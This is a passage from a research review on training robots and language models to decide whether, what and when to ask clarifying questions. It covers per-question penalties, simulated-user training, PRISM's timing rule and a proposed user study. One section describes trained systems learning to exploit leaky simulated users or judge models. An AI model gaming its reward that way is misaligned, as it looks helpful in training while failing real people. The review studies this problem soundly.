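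Finally, the scoring has to allow open questions. The simulated user in HiL-Bench rejects overly broad questions and matches each question to at most one blocker. Under those rules, "Which features matter?" would probably count as irrelevant, even though one good answer could identify all the relevant features. A test of feature queries should score each question by everything the learner gains from the answer, with a penalty for the time the person takes to reply.

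## Training experiments: teaching a system when to ask

Researchers can also train a system with the scores they use to test its questions. The system tries different ways of asking, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Most such experiments have taught systems what to ask. Fewer have taught them whether to ask, and very few have dealt with when to ask.

### Robots that choose between kinds of question

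In *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova (2018) had a robot learn to recognise main dishes, snacks, fruit and drinks so that it could later help with lunch. At each turn the robot could ask for an example of a category, ask for the category of an object in view, ask which features help to tell the categories apart, or stay silent. It could ask about features only once. It had 90 features to learn from, including some of no obvious use, such as its own joint positions.

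The robot decides by predicting how each question would change a score:

score = w1·separation + w2·balance

Separation is the gap between the probabilities of the most and least likely objects in view for each category, averaged over all categories. Balance is the number of examples of the rarest category divided by the number of examples of the most common one. The robot simulates the possible answers to each question and averages the resulting scores. It asks the question with the highest average only if that average is higher than its current score.

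Suppose both weights are 0.5, the separation is 0.40, and the robot has two examples of fruit and four of snacks, so the balance is 0.5. Its score is 0.45. A question that should raise the separation to 0.44 would bring the score to 0.47, so the robot asks it. A question that would probably produce a fifth snack and a separation of 0.42 would lower the score to 0.41, so the robot doesn't ask it.

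In the first task, packing a lunchbox, the objects never changed. Strategies designed to use the feature question levelled off after about 20 questions. Two strategies that only collected examples took about 40 to level off and still hadn't caught up, although they selected features automatically. A strategy that picked questions at random improved sharply in sessions where it happened to ask about features.

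In the second task, preparing lunch, objects changed during the session, as when pasta went from the box to a pot to a bowl. When the scene changed every turn, the decision rule did about as well as strategies with a fixed order of questions. When it changed only every 20 turns, the decision rule did significantly better than all the other strategies. The others asked at every turn and used up their 60 questions on three scenes, while the decision rule spread its questions over 374 turns and saw about 19 scenes. However, the score does not include a penalty for the teacher's effort, and 52% of the rule's questions in the slow version were requests for examples, compared with 13% for the fixed-order strategies.

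In a later experiment, *Active Learning within Constrained Environments through Imitation of an Expert Questioner* (2019) trained a system to choose its questions. The system's objective accounted for both learning progress and outside constraints, and it learned the weights in that objective from three sessions in which an expert asked the questions. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, with the expert's questions as the demonstrations. The system outperformed the other active learners under most of the constrained conditions.

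The expert in this experiment and the teacher in the earlier one were both authors on the papers, so they knew what the robot needed. Both robots learned to classify objects, which doesn't require reward weights.

### Scoring a question by the answers it makes possible

Developers often train language models by showing raters a conversation and asking them to rank several candidates for the next reply. A clarifying question gives the user more work and no answer, so a rater may well prefer a confident guess. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models ask so rarely. Their remedy is to judge a question by what happens after the user replies:

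1. The model writes six candidate questions and one direct answer.
2. Several simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, reply to each question, and the model then answers each user.
3. A question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. The direct answer's score is the share of users it satisfies straight away.
4. Training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

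Suppose three people ask who won last year's football championship. Two mean soccer and one means American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies two of them, while asking "Which sport do you mean?" can satisfy all three. A poor question, such as "Do you want the final score too?", doesn't help the model learn which sport each person means, so it satisfies no more people than the direct answer. If all three people mean soccer, the direct answer and the good question satisfy the same number of people, and the direct answer is preferred.

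Zhang and colleagues tested the method on short factual questions. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how closely the answers match the ones the users expected.

| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained on single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
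| Always asks, then trained on later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Training on later answers clearly improved the questions. Training on ratings of single replies helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other models. This only weakly supports the suspicion about raters, because the ratings came from an existing reward model that compared questions only with other questions, not with direct answers.

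The models learned much less about whether to ask. The version of Llama 2 that could make this choice answered directly 44% of the time and scored 24.3. It scored 23.4 when the questions it answered directly were picked at random at the same rate. The model's own decisions matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the random decisions.

An earlier method, GATE, from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, prompts a model to ask questions without training it to do so. Its developers found it sometimes more accurate and less effort for users than the alternatives they tried. In 2024, Andukuri and colleagues added training with STaR-GATE. They had a model question simulated users with different personas, and kept the conversations that made a reference answer more likely. When Zhang and colleagues tried a similar likelihood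 score on three models, it gave F1 scores of 27.2, 35.9 and 31.5, each lower than the score from checking final answers.

### CollabLLM: rewarding the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer conversations and to replies of every kind. For each candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply then earns the average of

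task score − length penalty + interactivity

over these continuations. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the conversation, up to a maximum of 1. A language model judges interactivity on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the untrained model and with a version whose prompt encouraged it to ask questions. The table shows results for one of their training methods, in which the model kept producing new conversations during training.

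| Task | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documents (similarity to the target) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is an average of relative improvements over the prompted version. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. The trained model also used 8% to 18% fewer tokens. Its interactivity rose most, but this is weak evidence of better conversations because the reward includes a similar judgment.

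CollabLLM jointly learned whether to ask, what to ask, and when to make suggestions or simply write. The penalty applies to length, so it is very small for a short, needless question.

### A price for each question

A more direct training objective is

reward = task score − price × number of questions

Suppose an agent receives three kinds of request and can ask one question about each.

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Score without asking | Score after asking | Gain |
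|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 95 | 97 | 2 |
| Slightly vague | 30% | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| Very vague | 20% | 40 | 90 | 50 |

The best policy is to ask whenever the gain exceeds the price.

| Price | Requests with a question | Average task score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| 5 | 50% | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| 20 | 20% | 86.5 | 82.5 |
| 60 | 0% | 76.5 | 76.5 |

When there is no penalty for asking, the agent questions even every user whose request is clear, just to gain 2 points. A penalty of 60 stops it from asking even when it will probably fail.

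This assumes that the agent can tell the three kinds of request apart. If it can't, it has to treat every request alike, and the average gain from asking is 15.5 points. It then asks about every request as long as the penalty for asking is below 15.5. With a penalty of 20, it never asks and earns 76.5 points, 6 fewer than the selective agent.

The penalty for asking a question can also stop an agent from asking before it has learned to ask well. If the penalty is 20 points and the agent's early questions about very vague requests add only 10, each question loses 10 points overall. Training then makes the agent ask less often, and it may never discover the question that adds 50.

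Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a small language model, Gemma 2 9B, on an objective of this kind. Task scores run from 0 to 100. Each clarifying question subtracts 0, 2 or 20 points, and each word of the answer also carries a penalty. The prompt includes both penalties, so a single model can learn to adapt to them. Another copy of Gemma plays the user and knows the intended meaning. For example, a question about Louisville's national basketball championships could be about the men's team or the women's.

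The model can answer right away or ask a question first, and either way it can give one answer or several. For each request and pair of penalties, the researchers average the reward of each of these four options over the possible meanings of the request. They then train the model on the best conversations that follow the option with the highest average. Without the averaging, a lucky guess that the user meant the men's team would score higher than asking a question.

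On ambiguous trivia questions, the trained model earned an average reward of 6.6. The untrained model earned 1.3 when it always answered directly. A version trained mainly on direct answers earned 3.6, so part of the improvement came from better answers. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained model earned 54.3, compared with 42.4 for always answering directly and 45.5 for always asking.

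The price had the intended effect on the trivia questions.

| Model | Asks at price 0 | Asks at price 2 | Asks at price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as the penalty for asking rose, so stating the penalty in the prompt isn't always enough to make a model ask less. The trained model also adjusted smoothly to penalties it hadn't seen in training, but it was less reliable on individual requests. When raising the penalty from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was best, the model made the right change in 45% of cases on trivia and 62% on finance. Berant and colleagues taught the model whether to ask and, to some extent, what to ask. The model had nothing to learn about timing because it could ask at most one question, always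 before answering.

### Stopping too early

In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out what an expression in a dialogue refers to. The untrained model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that didn't need one and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous cases. It was no more accurate than a version that never asked (78.2% compared with 79.2%), and asking questions lowered its reward from 0.584 to 0.486.

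A model trained by supervised learning stopped after the right number of questions in 89.1% of the cases that needed two and 66.7% of those that needed three. A model trained with ArCHer, a reinforcement learning method, earned a similar overall reward but stopped correctly in only 64.7% and 34.2% of these cases, usually because it gave its answer one question too early. In one training run with another method, GRPO, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. This may be the same problem as in the door and rug example, where neither answer is very useful without the other. If most cases need few questions, a model can earn a good average reward even if it stops too early on the rest.

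One way to keep a model asking questions is to reward each question separately. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) first trains a model on example conversations so that it starts with reasonable questions. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward both the final outcome and the information gained from each question.

Instead of a fixed penalty per question, *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026), which is about coding, sets a limit on the average number of questions per task and maximises the task score within that limit. In the example above, a limit of 0.2 questions per request leads to the same behaviour as any penalty between 15 and 50, but a designer may find the limit easier to choose. The method counts each question within a message separately. Otherwise, an agent could stay within the limit by asking about the file format, the date range and the columns in one message.

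### Learning to please a simulated user

A simulated user often has the full answer in its prompt and may reveal more than a person would. Suppose it answers "Could you tell me more?" with every missing detail, so asking adds 50 points to the agent's score in training. Real people answer vaguely, so asking them adds only 5. If each question carries a 20-point penalty, the agent gains 30 points by asking in training but loses 15 by asking real people. A larger penalty wouldn't fix this, because it would also discourage good questions.

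Zhang and colleagues' results may show such a leak. Asking clarifying questions raised Llama 3's score on unambiguous questions from 31.2 to 42.9, although these had only one meaning. The researchers take this as evidence that asking helps models recover correct answers in general. But the simulated user knew the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it word for word, but the remaining replies could still have narrowed down the possibilities.

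Berant and colleagues guarded against a different shortcut by discarding conversations in which the simulated user ignored the assistant's answer and used its own knowledge. Testing with a simulated user built on another developer's language model would reveal some of the remaining shortcuts, but the two models may behave unrealistically in the same ways.

A system can also learn to exploit a model that judges its questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards asking at suitable times and asking questions that a judge considers good. It reports a success rate 80% higher than the untrained model's and about 5% higher than Claude Sonnet 4's. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains a small model to write questions about software tasks, with a larger model as the judge. The judge first tries to answer each question from the information already available, which exposes redundant questions. This check is harder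 to exploit than a general impression of quality, but it doesn't establish that the user can answer the question or that the answer would change the code.

### PRISM: choosing the moment to speak

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, train an assistant that watches someone work and decides when to offer help nobody has asked for. It estimates the probability that the person needs help and the probability that they would accept an offer. It speaks if

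P(accept) ≥ C_false / (C_false + P(need)·C_missed)

where C_false is the cost of an unwanted offer and C_missed is the cost of staying silent when the person needed help and would have accepted it. Suppose these costs are 1 and 2. If the person almost certainly needs help (90%), the assistant speaks when the chance of acceptance is at least 36%. If they probably don't (10%), it waits for 83%. Doubling the cost of an unwanted offer raises these thresholds to 53% and 91%.

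The training uses recorded activity in coding, writing and daily life instead of a simulated user. A large model, DeepSeek-R1, goes through the recordings and estimates both probabilities. The researchers keep the examples in which its offers were acceptable and its estimates accurate, and train Qwen3 8B on 1,800 of them. Three language models decide by majority vote whether each offer was needed and acceptable. Their verdicts matched the consensus of human volunteers 89.1% of the time.

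| Model | Opportunities it caught | Offers that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier trained assistant (Qwen2 7B) | 100% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 73.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 8B with PRISM | 98.9% | 22.9% |

Fu and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the earlier assistant, whose share of unwanted offers was more than twice PRISM's. The untrained Qwen3 8B is a fairer baseline because it is the same model. PRISM reduced unwanted offers only slightly compared with that baseline, and mainly caught opportunities the untrained model had missed.

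The costs are set outside the trained model, so a designer can make the assistant quieter without retraining it. But the rule depends on accurate probabilities. With the untrained model's estimates, a fixed threshold of 50% had an F1 score of 80.7, compared with 70.3 for a threshold that varied with need.

PRISM learned when to speak, so it is more relevant to timing than most work on clarification. A robot could use a similar rule to decide when to ask about features, based on the probability that a feature is underspecified and the probability that the teacher is free to answer. The robot's rule would also have to account for the chance of a wrong answer, which PRISM's rule leaves out.

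### Do the gains carry over to people and new tasks?

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence with real people in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They removed up to 15 details from descriptions of photographs and trained Qwen3 8B to recover them by asking questions, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the simulated user. The reward was the share of removed details that appeared in the model's final description, with no penalty per question.

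Training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2% when the model could ask one question per missing detail. When neither model could ask questions, the trained one recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than from guessing better.

Then 76 people each tried to reproduce six photographs, three with the trained model and three with the untrained one. They wrote their own requests and could stop answering questions at any time. With the trained model, they matched the photographs significantly better, answered significantly fewer questions and spent less time. The benefit therefore didn't depend on quirks of the simulated user. As in the studies with the mug, however, the researchers chose the participants' goals for them.

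In this experiment, people decided when to stop, because the model kept asking until they did. In simulations where the model could stop by itself, it asked too few questions, and the share of details it recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points on average. Training with simulated users who sometimes lost patience didn't help. When tested with such users, the model trained with them recovered 65.9% of the details, while the model trained only with patient users recovered 69.1%. Training also made questions 22 to 37 words longer in simulation, so the number of questions alone can understate the effort they require.

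CollabLLM's study was larger, with 201 people who each wrote a document with one of three assistants. People using the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction than those using the untrained one and spent 10.4% less time. They also spent 15.6% less time than people using the version prompted to ask, which often asked unnecessary questions. But everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show when people would have preferred the assistant to stop asking. One participant complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

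Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on coding conversations would ask sensibly about passages of text.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |

The difference between the two columns grew from about 7 points to 25, so the model had learned something general about ambiguity. It also asked nearly three times as many needless questions as before. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much of a burden a question is, which the training never specified.

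### What feature queries would require

These results support training a robot to phrase its feature queries better, but they give less support for training it to decide when to ask. Gulati and colleagues point out that earlier methods for learning to ask treat information as equally useful at any point in a task. A robot learning a reward also has to choose whether to ask before the teacher starts, between demonstrations, or later during its own work.

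Training on single tasks would also undervalue the answers. A robot trained on one trip past the laptop at a time would learn not to ask questions that are worth asking only if the answers are used over several trips.

The simulated teacher would also need to neglect features the way real people do, or the robot would learn to ask at moments that are useful only in the simulation. A language model playing a user can withhold a detail because its prompt tells it to, whereas a person who forgets the laptop halfway through a movement doesn't know that anything is missing.

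None of these studies trained a robot to decide when to ask real teachers about features. Bullard and colleagues came closest, but their robot could ask about features only once per session, and an author gave the answers.

### An experiment on timing

An experiment to fill this gap could start with simulated teachers in the mug task. Each teacher would have its own feature weights, some of them zero, and would take a given feature into account only some of the time. About a fifth of its answers would be wrong, roughly the rate at which people missed relevant features in the earlier robot study. At each step, the robot could ask for a demonstration, ask whether a feature matters, or continue without asking. The robot's reward would be the teacher's true reward over many new arrangements of the table, minus a penalty for each second of the teacher's time.

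The researchers would then test the trained robot with people who have their own preferences and other work to do, so that a badly timed question has a real cost. Each person would teach four versions of the robot in random order, with the same total time for each:

- The trained robot chooses its questions and their timing.
- The robot chooses its questions in the same way, but asks them at times copied from another person's session.
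- The robot follows a simple rule, such as asking after three demonstrations about the feature that varied most.
- The robot never asks and assumes that few features matter.

The version with copied times is the most important control because the trained robot could do better than the simple rule just by asking better questions. If it also does better than the version with copied times, the timing itself helped.

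Afterwards, each person would watch pairs of movements on new tables, without knowing which robot made which, and choose the movement they prefer in each pair. They would also report how disruptive the questions were, and the researchers would measure how much other work they finished. If people prefer the trained robot to the version with copied times in 60% of pairs, detecting this with 80% power would take about 194 independent choices. But choices by the same person aren't independent. If each person makes ten choices and the correlation between those choices is 0.2, the study would need about 55 people, more than four times as many as in either of the user studies with the mug.
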